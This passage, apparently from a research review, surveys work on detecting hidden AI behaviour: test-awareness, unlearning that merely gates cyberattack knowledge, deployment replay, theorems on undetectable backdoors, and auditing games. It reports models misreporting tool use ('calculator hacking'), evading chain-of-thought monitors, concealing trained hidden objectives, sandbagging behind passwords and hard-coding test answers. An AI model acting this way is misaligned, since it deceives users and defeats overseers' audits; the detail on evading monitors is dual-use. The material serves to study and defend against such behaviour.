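| Harmful actions in the Agentic Misalignment scenarios | 56.3% | 3.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4.5% | 12.3% |

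Fine-tuning on unrelated documents did not produce comparable gains, so the descriptions seem to have caused the improvement. It also appeared in responses that never mentioned a test, so testers would not remove the effect by discarding every transcript that mentions one.

The more obvious explanation is that the models learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, but documents full of ethical dilemmas and harmful requests might instead have made them more cautious everywhere, and so really safer. Both explanations predict better scores on safety tests. The rise in refusals of harmless requests favours general caution, though a model could also recognise a benchmark of harmless requests as a test. The study did not compare the models on harmful requests with none of the seven traits, in a setting that resembles real use. Researchers would need that comparison to separate the explanations,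 because a cautious model would still refuse and a model that had learned to recognise tests would not.

### Unlearning that installs a gate

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. They usually check the result with an exam on the subject and treat a score near chance as success. Shone and Dunlap also used a second test, and found that most unlearning methods seem only to hide knowledge about cyberattacks.

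The exam, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. On the usual version, in which the model picks a letter from A to D, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

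The report describes two ways of hiding an answer. In the first, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that disrupts the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam worked this way. In the second, the model seems to reach the answer partway through its layers and then suppresses it shortly before the output. In this second kind, training had strengthened neurons that are active on all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

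Interventions support this account. With two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, the unlearned models' activations shifted in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the missing answers.

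The gate works like a backdoor in reverse, because the dangerous ability is still the default and a topic triggers the gate that switches it off. The developers chose the topic and intended the model to forget it, but training produced a conditional rule that passed the test. A prompt on that topic may still get an answer if it doesn't activate the gate. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also found that models that pass standard tests of forgetting can reveal the information when researchers change the questions or use strategic prompts.

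Further training can also restore knowledge that a model was supposed to have unlearned. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts they had been trained to forget, then tested them on other such facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* attributes this kind of recovery to neurons that form during unlearning and counteract the stored knowledge, and proposes a training method meant to prevent them from forming.

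Ranking the right answer first is much easier than using the knowledge in an attack, so the 14 models may not be as dangerous as they were before. The other nine may have lost the knowledge, but the test doesn't rule out that they still have it, because they may have a gate that also lowers the probabilities of the answers.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid tests that look like tests by using real requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses people's past conversations with an older model. The company removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Other models grade the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new kinds. After the release, the company can check its predictions against how the model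 behaved.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about the use of tools. It measured accuracy by how many times too high or too low a prediction was:

error = max(predicted rate / actual rate, actual rate / predicted rate)

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum and presents this to the user as a search. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences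 between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix.

When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13. However, for GPT-5.4 replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model. It did better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially.

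Replay also largely removes the cues that distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from an evaluation or from real use:

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation | Written reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
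| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29.06% |

Similar percentages don't prove that the model treats replayed and real conversations identically, because it might flag different conversations in each set. For coding agents, where the simulation also has to imitate files and network services, the researchers ran a stricter test. They showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one from the same starting point and asked which was real. With the best version of the simulation, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

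The method's main limit is that it can miss rare behaviours. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For misbehaviour of an unknown kind, the threshold the researchers set in advance was higher, at about 3 cases in 100,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations.

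The study also left out conversations with file attachments, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, so a behaviour confined to those would not appear in its main results. Old conversations can't contain tools that didn't exist at the time. Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so replay is less effective if newer models write down less of their reasoning.

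### Looking for a context that nobody chose

Unlike a planted phrase, a context such as "this seems to be real" has no exact wording for a scanner to recover. It depends on many cues, including file names, dates, the tone of the emails and whether the tools return plausible errors. Changing one cue at a time may reveal nothing if the model responds only to several together, and 20 yes-or-no cues allow about a million combinations. Because nobody planted the condition, nobody can confirm that an auditor has found the right one. If the behaviour appears only when there is no sign of a test, ordinary testing is nearly useless, because each recognisable test switches the behaviour off.

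In other respects, accidental contexts should be easier to find. An attacker can make a trigger as rare as they like, but ordinary training doesn't require an accidental one to be rare. Calculator hacking was common enough that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model that did it. The model may also respond gradually to an accidental context, so testers can make a scenario slightly more realistic and see whether the model's awareness of being tested falls, which wouldn't work for an exact password. Accidental contexts are also more likely to involve concepts that interpretability tools can already put into words, such as "fictional". The developer also has the training data and a strong reason to search it, which is how Anthropic traced the replies in Russian.

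These advantages may shrink as developers act on what they find. If they train away each behaviour that a test reveals, only the behaviours that tests miss will remain, even though nobody meant to hide them. Anthropic trained a model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios almost identical to its tests, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, misbehaviour fell to 3%.

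Training on text about monitoring could have a similar effect. In *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation* (2026), researchers at the University of Canterbury and Google DeepMind reported that fine-tuning on descriptions of a monitor raised one model's rate of undetected deception on a task from 1.7% to 25.7%. The documents explained how to avoid the monitor but contained no examples of disguised reasoning. The effect largely disappeared when the documents made up only a tenth of the training text.

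## What mathematics proves about detecting backdoors

Every practical search for an unknown trigger misses some backdoors, which leaves open whether better tools would find them. Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved that no efficient tool can find backdoors in some kinds of models, and that a defence always works for others. Each proof depends on exact assumptions about the model, the attacker and the defender, and language models satisfy only some of those assumptions.

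### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) first defined the problem precisely. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The bank wants to know whether its model has such a backdoor.

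Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. A test T is any program that examines a model and answers yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is undetectable if this gap is negligible for every such test:

gap = |P(T answers yes on h) − P(T answers yes on h̃)|

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can do essentially better than guessing at whether a model is backdoored or clean. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs, while white-box undetectability also covers tests that receive the complete description of the model, including every weight.

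The black-box result applies to any procedure for training a classifier, including one that trains a transformer. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an assumption that most of modern cryptography also needs. An inspector with all the weights might notice suspicious extra machinery in the network, because the construction does not hide it. Without the key, however, the inspector could not feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Backdoors of this kind can also survive any amount of further training by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights.

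The white-box result is much narrower, applying only to two families of networks with a single hidden layer, one using cosines and the other ReLU. For the cosine networks, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. For the ReLU networks, the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a faint pattern involving only a few of the variables in noisy data (the sparse PCA problem). Both results hold even if the inspector can see the training data as well as the weights.

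In these networks, training changes only the output layer and leaves the hidden layer's random weights fixed. Gradient descent adjusts every layer of a transformer, which might destroy the backdoor or make it visible. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive training. The result shows that no general method can certify every kind of network, but it doesn't show that a transformer can contain a backdoor that is invisible in its weights.

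*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that the 2022 paper did not check whether the key gives its owner any real advantage. For the cosine networks, the key gives none, because someone without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

### Extensions to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks of any depth, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that the network maps to nearly the same output. Such pairs could produce false matches in a system that compares images, for example. Up to constants and logarithmic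 factors, the theorem gives:

distance between honest and backdoored models ≤ √(m/n)

advantage of the key's owner ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

The distance is the largest difference in probability that any test could detect, even with unlimited computing time. β measures how much the later layers distort differences. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the distance is about 0.1, so the best possible inspector would identify the backdoored model about 55% of the time instead of 50%. The advantage grows with 2¹⁰⁰.

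An inspector with unlimited time could find the colliding pairs by trying everything, but would also find them in honestly trained models, because all networks of this type contain such pairs. The backdoor consists of knowing where one is. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use for the same fact: a developer could prove it trained a model by revealing a pair that nobody else could have found. Certifying that a model contains no such pair would therefore be false even if the supplier were trustworthy, and the buyer instead wants to rule out that the supplier knows one.

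Training an ordinary transformer does not freeze its first layer or keep the later layers within the required limits. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that gives white-box guarantees for a class of language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. This obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. The theorem also requires the honest models to contain obfuscated programs, which would look suspicious in an ordinary language model. Other results from 2026 concern image classifiers, including already trained ones.

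### A game between attacker and defender

Because it can be impossible to judge a model on its own, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task. The defender judges the model together with one particular input, as a monitor would while the model is in use.

The attacker begins by choosing a distribution of inputs and an honest function f, which answers yes or no, from some class of functions. Chance then picks the trigger x* from that distribution. Knowing the trigger, the attacker looks for a backdoored function f* in the same class that meets two conditions:

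P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, for a random input x

f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

The function f and its backdoored version f* must disagree on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. A coin toss then decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with its trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which one it is. If the attacker could not meet the conditions, the defender automatically wins the backdoored rounds.

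Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so f* can differ from f on only one input. Suppose also that the class contains only threshold rules, which answer "yes" from some number upwards. If f has its threshold at 40, the attacker can move it to 41, which changes the answer on 40, or to 39, which changes the answer on 39. No other trigger is possible. The defender can reject an input if it equals the threshold of the function they received or is one below it. This test catches every backdoor that meets the conditions and wrongly rejects an honest pair at most 2% of the time, so the defender wins at least 99% of games.

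Now suppose the class contains every possible table of 100 yes-or-no answers. The attacker fills in f by tossing a coin 100 times and later flips the answer at the trigger. The altered table is still a list of 100 random answers, so even a defender with unlimited time cannot tell where the trigger is and wins only half of these games.

The difference between the two cases is the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every combination of answers. It is 1 for the threshold rules and 100 for the tables. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a defender with unlimited time, the best guaranteed chance of winning is, up to a constant factor c:

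max(½, 1 − c × VC × ε)

Their defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function itself, and uses only those labels to predict the answer on the input in question. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most about a 20% chance of including one where f and f* disagree, so the prediction usually reflects the honest function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions contradict the suspect function's answer.

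The best known prediction method for an arbitrary class takes exponential time, so this defence is impractical for large classes. A fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class is all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that can carry out any computation of moderate length. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

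The two theorems can apply to the same game. Suppose each input has 200 bits, a circuit takes a million bits to describe, and f* differs from f on a single input:

VC ≤ 1,000,000

ε = 2⁻²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶¹

VC × ε < 10⁻⁵⁴

The circuit's description contains enough information to expose the trigger, so a defender with unlimited time would almost never lose. But no efficient procedure can extract that information, so a fast defender could do little better than guess at random. This is more discouraging than the limits on instruments that lose information, because here the defender has all the information needed.

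The trigger in the game is chosen at random, which favours the defender because real attackers choose their own. Defences that work in the game may therefore fail against real attackers, but the impossibility result is stronger because it holds even when the defender has this advantage.

### Detecting a backdoor from its mechanism

Some defences in the game examine how a function reaches its answer, which is close to what interpretability researchers hope to do. Christiano and colleagues found a very fast one for decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about the input and give an answer at the end of each branch. The defender counts the questions on the path the input takes and rejects the input if there are too many.

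For instance, take a tree with 1,000 leaves and suppose all inputs are equally likely. A random input reaches a given leaf 30 questions deep with probability 2⁻³⁰, so its total chance of reaching a leaf at least that deep is below one in a million. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the honest tree and at depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees give different answers on every input that follows both paths, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, then a + b must be at least 60, so a or b must be at least 30. It is almost certainly b, because the attacker chose the honest tree before the trigger was picked at random.

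Searching a neural network for components that receive unusual inputs when the trigger appears might not reveal a backdoor. In a simpler setting, Thomas Read wrote two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input, yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives every possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Checking the gates one by one therefore reveals nothing rare on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event obvious, so a detector might first have to find the right way to describe the computation. The same could be true of a neural network backdoor whose parts are all active in normal use.

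### Attackers who supply only data

Someone who poisons training data has less power than someone who supplies finished weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows how much less, for attacks that work by giving training examples the wrong labels. In such an attack, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. Kaneko writes the argument as:

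h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by training a model on inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. If the training procedure reliably works, a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too, then predict whether a new input is a trigger by checking whether it sets off the backdoor in the resulting model. Training therefore can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can influence the model only through the labels.

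Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the key was chosen to make recovering the rule a hard cryptographic problem.

This theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, which an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor lacks. After an attack, however, the defender might find examples in logs and could then block triggers that the attacker had not yet used. The theorem also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs to fit a secret, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or edit the weights. Kaneko notes that the known cryptographic backdoors all use methods of this kind.

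*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves, in a standard model of learning from examples, that a learning problem's vulnerability to backdoors planted through data poisoning depends on its memorisation capacity. This is roughly how many arbitrary labels the learner can store without becoming less accurate on its real task. Large language models can memorise a great deal of text, so the result gives little reason to expect them to be naturally resistant.

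### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Or Zamir, one of the four researchers behind the 2022 theorems, has suggested that it might be possible to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, much as people wash their hands without checking them for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is sometimes possible, even when no efficient test could detect the backdoor.

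They introduce the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and computes:

(x + u) + (y − u)

To add 36 and 59 modulo 100 with the random number u = 20, the user asks the program for 36 + 20 = 56, then 59 − 20 = 39, and finally 56 + 39 = 95. Each of the three calls fails 15% of the time, so at most 45% of attempts go wrong. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

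A backdoor is harder to handle because an attacker chooses where the errors are. For models that should compute a nearly linear function, Goldwasser and colleagues estimate the answer on a suspicious input from the model's answers at two other points. They pick these points at random on a line through the suspicious input, so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. A useful model answers most ordinary inputs accurately, so both answers are probably good, and the defender extends the line through them to get the estimate. Taking the median of many such estimates removes the remaining bad ones. The number of queries needed does not grow with the number of input variables.

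In the basic version of the method, an error in the model's ordinary answers can grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, those answers would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 to guarantee a final error below 1. A refined version reduces this growth if the noise in the true answers is harmless. Other versions handle polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

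These guarantees hold however the attacker built the model, so obfuscation does not defeat them. But the defender has to know in advance that the correct answers follow some pattern, such as a nearly linear function. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some such assumption is necessary. If the correct answer on one input gives no information about the correct answer on another, this kind of defence takes at least as much work as training a new model. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in the correct continuations of text, so the method does not yet apply to language models.

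A simpler defence, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. The 2022 paper proved that this removes backdoors triggered by changes much smaller than a chosen size. An attacker who knows the size can use larger changes, or corrupt the answers to every input near a target.

### Proofs from understanding a network

While backdoor removal treats the model as a black box, another approach is to understand a network well enough to prove how it behaves. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 (64⁴) possible inputs.

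Running a model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with sequence length. To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out what the models do. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This knowledge reduces the number of cases to check. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 33, it is enough to check simpler sequences that keep 50 as the largest number and 33 as the last, and fill the remaining places with at most one other number from the original. If the model answers all of these correctly, it provably answers the original correctly too. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for instance by replacing a large matrix with a simple approximation that captures the preference for larger numbers. The proofs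 assume the worst possible value for any part the explanation doesn't cover.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without bounding averages and variations separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

Every row uses the same models. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rely more on worst-case assumptions. Among proofs of similar length, those that used a more accurate approximation gave better guarantees. This suggests using such proofs to grade explanations, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends.

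Small unexplained parts of a computation are the main obstacle to further progress. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 unexplained errors of size 0.01 with random signs. They mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1, but unless we can prove that they cancel, we have to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and multiplied the results, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error would cause the same problem in a proof about a language model, across many more layers.

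Even a good accuracy guarantee does little to exclude a backdoor. A lower bound of 95.31% allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and one wrong answer is enough for a backdoor. The method can in principle prove bounds on other measures of behaviour, but excluding every trigger would need an exact bound, which only the exhaustive check provided in this experiment.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended this kind of work to an MLP layer with ReLU, in a small model that adds numbers modulo a fixed number. Gross and colleagues also suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume unexplained parts behave typically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on such estimates by calculating a network's average output from its weights instead of running it on samples. The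 method works for networks with random weights, but trained networks and networks that an adversary has chosen remain open problems. According to the paper, both will probably require information about how the weights were produced.

### Whether ordinary training resembles the attacker

A common objection to the impossibility theorems is that they describe an opponent who hides a secret with the best available cryptography, whereas ordinary training involves no such opponent. Christiano and colleagues largely accept this. They study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates only while it seems to be in training, and they consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuit. But they think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because its workings are so hard to follow. The theorems therefore give little reason to think that behaviour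 nobody planted is impossible to detect.

The results also give little reason for confidence. The defences that work in the game assume a random trigger, but when a model behaves badly outside training, the trigger depends on its architecture and data. Training a replacement model might also reproduce the problem, since a similar learning process caused it. Christiano and colleagues expect defences based on mechanisms to transfer better, but have few examples of them.

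The objection is much weaker when someone else supplies the weights, as when a user downloads a modified model from a public site. The supplier can depart from ordinary training in any way that escapes notice, so a worst-case analysis is appropriate, even though today's attackers may use much cruder methods. If an attacker controls only the labels of some training examples, Kaneko's more favourable theorem applies.

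A developer that trains its own model has evidence that the defender in these theorems lacks, including the training data, the random numbers and the intermediate weights. For example, anyone with the secret used to build the obfuscated circuit could easily detect its trigger. A supplier could share some of this advantage by proving cryptographically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the white-box backdoors of 2022 can be planted by tampering with those alone. Producing such a proof would currently take considerably more computation than the training. It would also be of little use to a customer who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model, a case that the 2022 paper leaves for future work.

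## Audits of models with known secrets, and the problems developers call unsolved

The theorems about backdoors describe the hardest cases an auditor could face. Researchers test auditors on easier cases by training a model to have a secret, giving it to people who don't know the secret, and seeing whether they find it. They call the model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game. Because the researchers know the secret, they can measure how often auditors succeed over a series of games, which they can't do with audits of ordinary models.

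### A model that pleased its grader

In 2025, Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game at Anthropic. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a substitute for human judgement. Marks and colleagues invented a research paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, listing 52 mistaken preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. The list included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a more harmful preference against advice to see a doctor. The researchers added documents about the paper to the training text of a Claude 3.5 Haiku model, then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

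The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known errors. A team that noticed the model adding chocolate, but not why it did so, had not identified that objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and didn't find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, stresses that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The comparison between teams can't establish this on its own, because the fourth team also lacked the weights.

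Later experiments support DeepMind's reading. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents to repeat the game many times. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the suspect model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs may work mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. If the texts that activate a feature most strongly include the incriminating documents, an auditor who looks up the feature will find them, but anyone with the data could have found them with an ordinary search.

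With an SAE, the auditor still doesn't have to think of the right search term. But if the audit succeeded by finding documents, it is little evidence of how well SAEs would work on a model whose bad behaviour did not come from such documents.

### The same game without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the game in 2026 with their natural language autoencoder (NLA). They trained it and an SAE on generic text that never mentioned the invented paper. But the NLA started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the paper, as they would in a real audit.

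The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. It could talk to the suspect model and use various sets of tools. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the suspect model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of the model's activations throughout the response, some of which labelled the chocolate as a known bias of reward models.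 Agents with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected the model's habits.

This is good evidence that a tool can recover a hidden motive without the data that instilled it. The agents still missed the motive in at least 85% of runs, though, and repeating the audit helps less than one might expect. If each run has a 12% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 reports is right is:

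1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

The auditor would also have 17 or 18 wrong reports, and outside a game there is no grader who knows which is which.

The result also depended on the layer. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. The grading rules mattered too. An earlier set gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so the researchers extended it and tuned the new version until it matched their own judgement of 22 reports.

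An NLA raised the agents' win rate even when they could search all of the model's training data. The agents won more often when they could search only the first stage of the data, which contained the documents about the invented paper, but the NLA didn't improve their win rate in that case. They searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from later training, and looked mostly there.

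The Jacobian lens has also shown words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a deliberately misaligned model, but the researchers had trained that model themselves and knew what to look for.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

A single model organism may be unusually easy or unusually hard to audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 of them, made from Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, including subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations on AI safety. The researchers instilled each behaviour in some models by training them on 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it.

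At this stage many models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In the milder version, the models learned to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter version also penalised confessions. The researchers used two ways of instilling each of 14 behaviours and two ways of preventing confessions, which produced 56 models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

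| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of its answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

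The three best tools are all black-box. Most of their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than chat alone.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessions, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the stricter training. Steering towards honesty hurt performance partly because the steered models often falsely confessed to misalignment, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

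The training method made an even larger difference. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% on those trained with the hardest, although the base model and the 14 behaviours were the same. On the hardest combination, agents did worse with most tools than with chat alone. A tool's success on one kind of model organism is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another.

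One of the behaviours resembles a trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped agents find this, likely because most of the tools read activations from 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't include a user from Anthropic. When agents had the model write user messages, with help in choosing the prompts, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agents followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the milder training.

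White-box tools did much better on a model that expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. With chat alone, agents found this behaviour in one run out of 16. They found it in eight runs with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, though they found it in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In two-thirds of the runs in which agents could have the model continue raw text without a helper, they never did so.

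Every model in the benchmark has a secret, so the results don't show how often an agent would accuse an innocent one. Even if that never happened, an audit that found nothing would be only moderate evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that an audit would find such a behaviour with probability s:

P(hidden behaviour | nothing found) = 0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9)

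At the best tool's success rate of 58%, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a secret from 10% to 4.5%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest models, a clean audit lowers that chance only to 8%.

### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, that did include models with no planted secret. A red team prepared five models for a blue team to examine. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could use the password to prove that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

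The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and flagging all three innocent models. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, the team got two right.

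The hardest sandbaggers to detect had learned to copy the outputs of a real, weaker model. Mahran's theorem implies that such an imitation could in principle be perfect. The imitations in the game were good enough to get past the blue team's reading and prompting.

Probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. They also raised false alarms on innocent models because of the distracting habits, and the blue team struggled to decide which readings to trust. Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. This restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the one the team had missed, but it sometimes improved innocent models as well.

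The exercise involved only ten models, including those in an easier practice game, and one blue team, so it is too small to establish a detection rate. It does show that competent auditors can do worse than chance when someone has prepared the models to mislead them.

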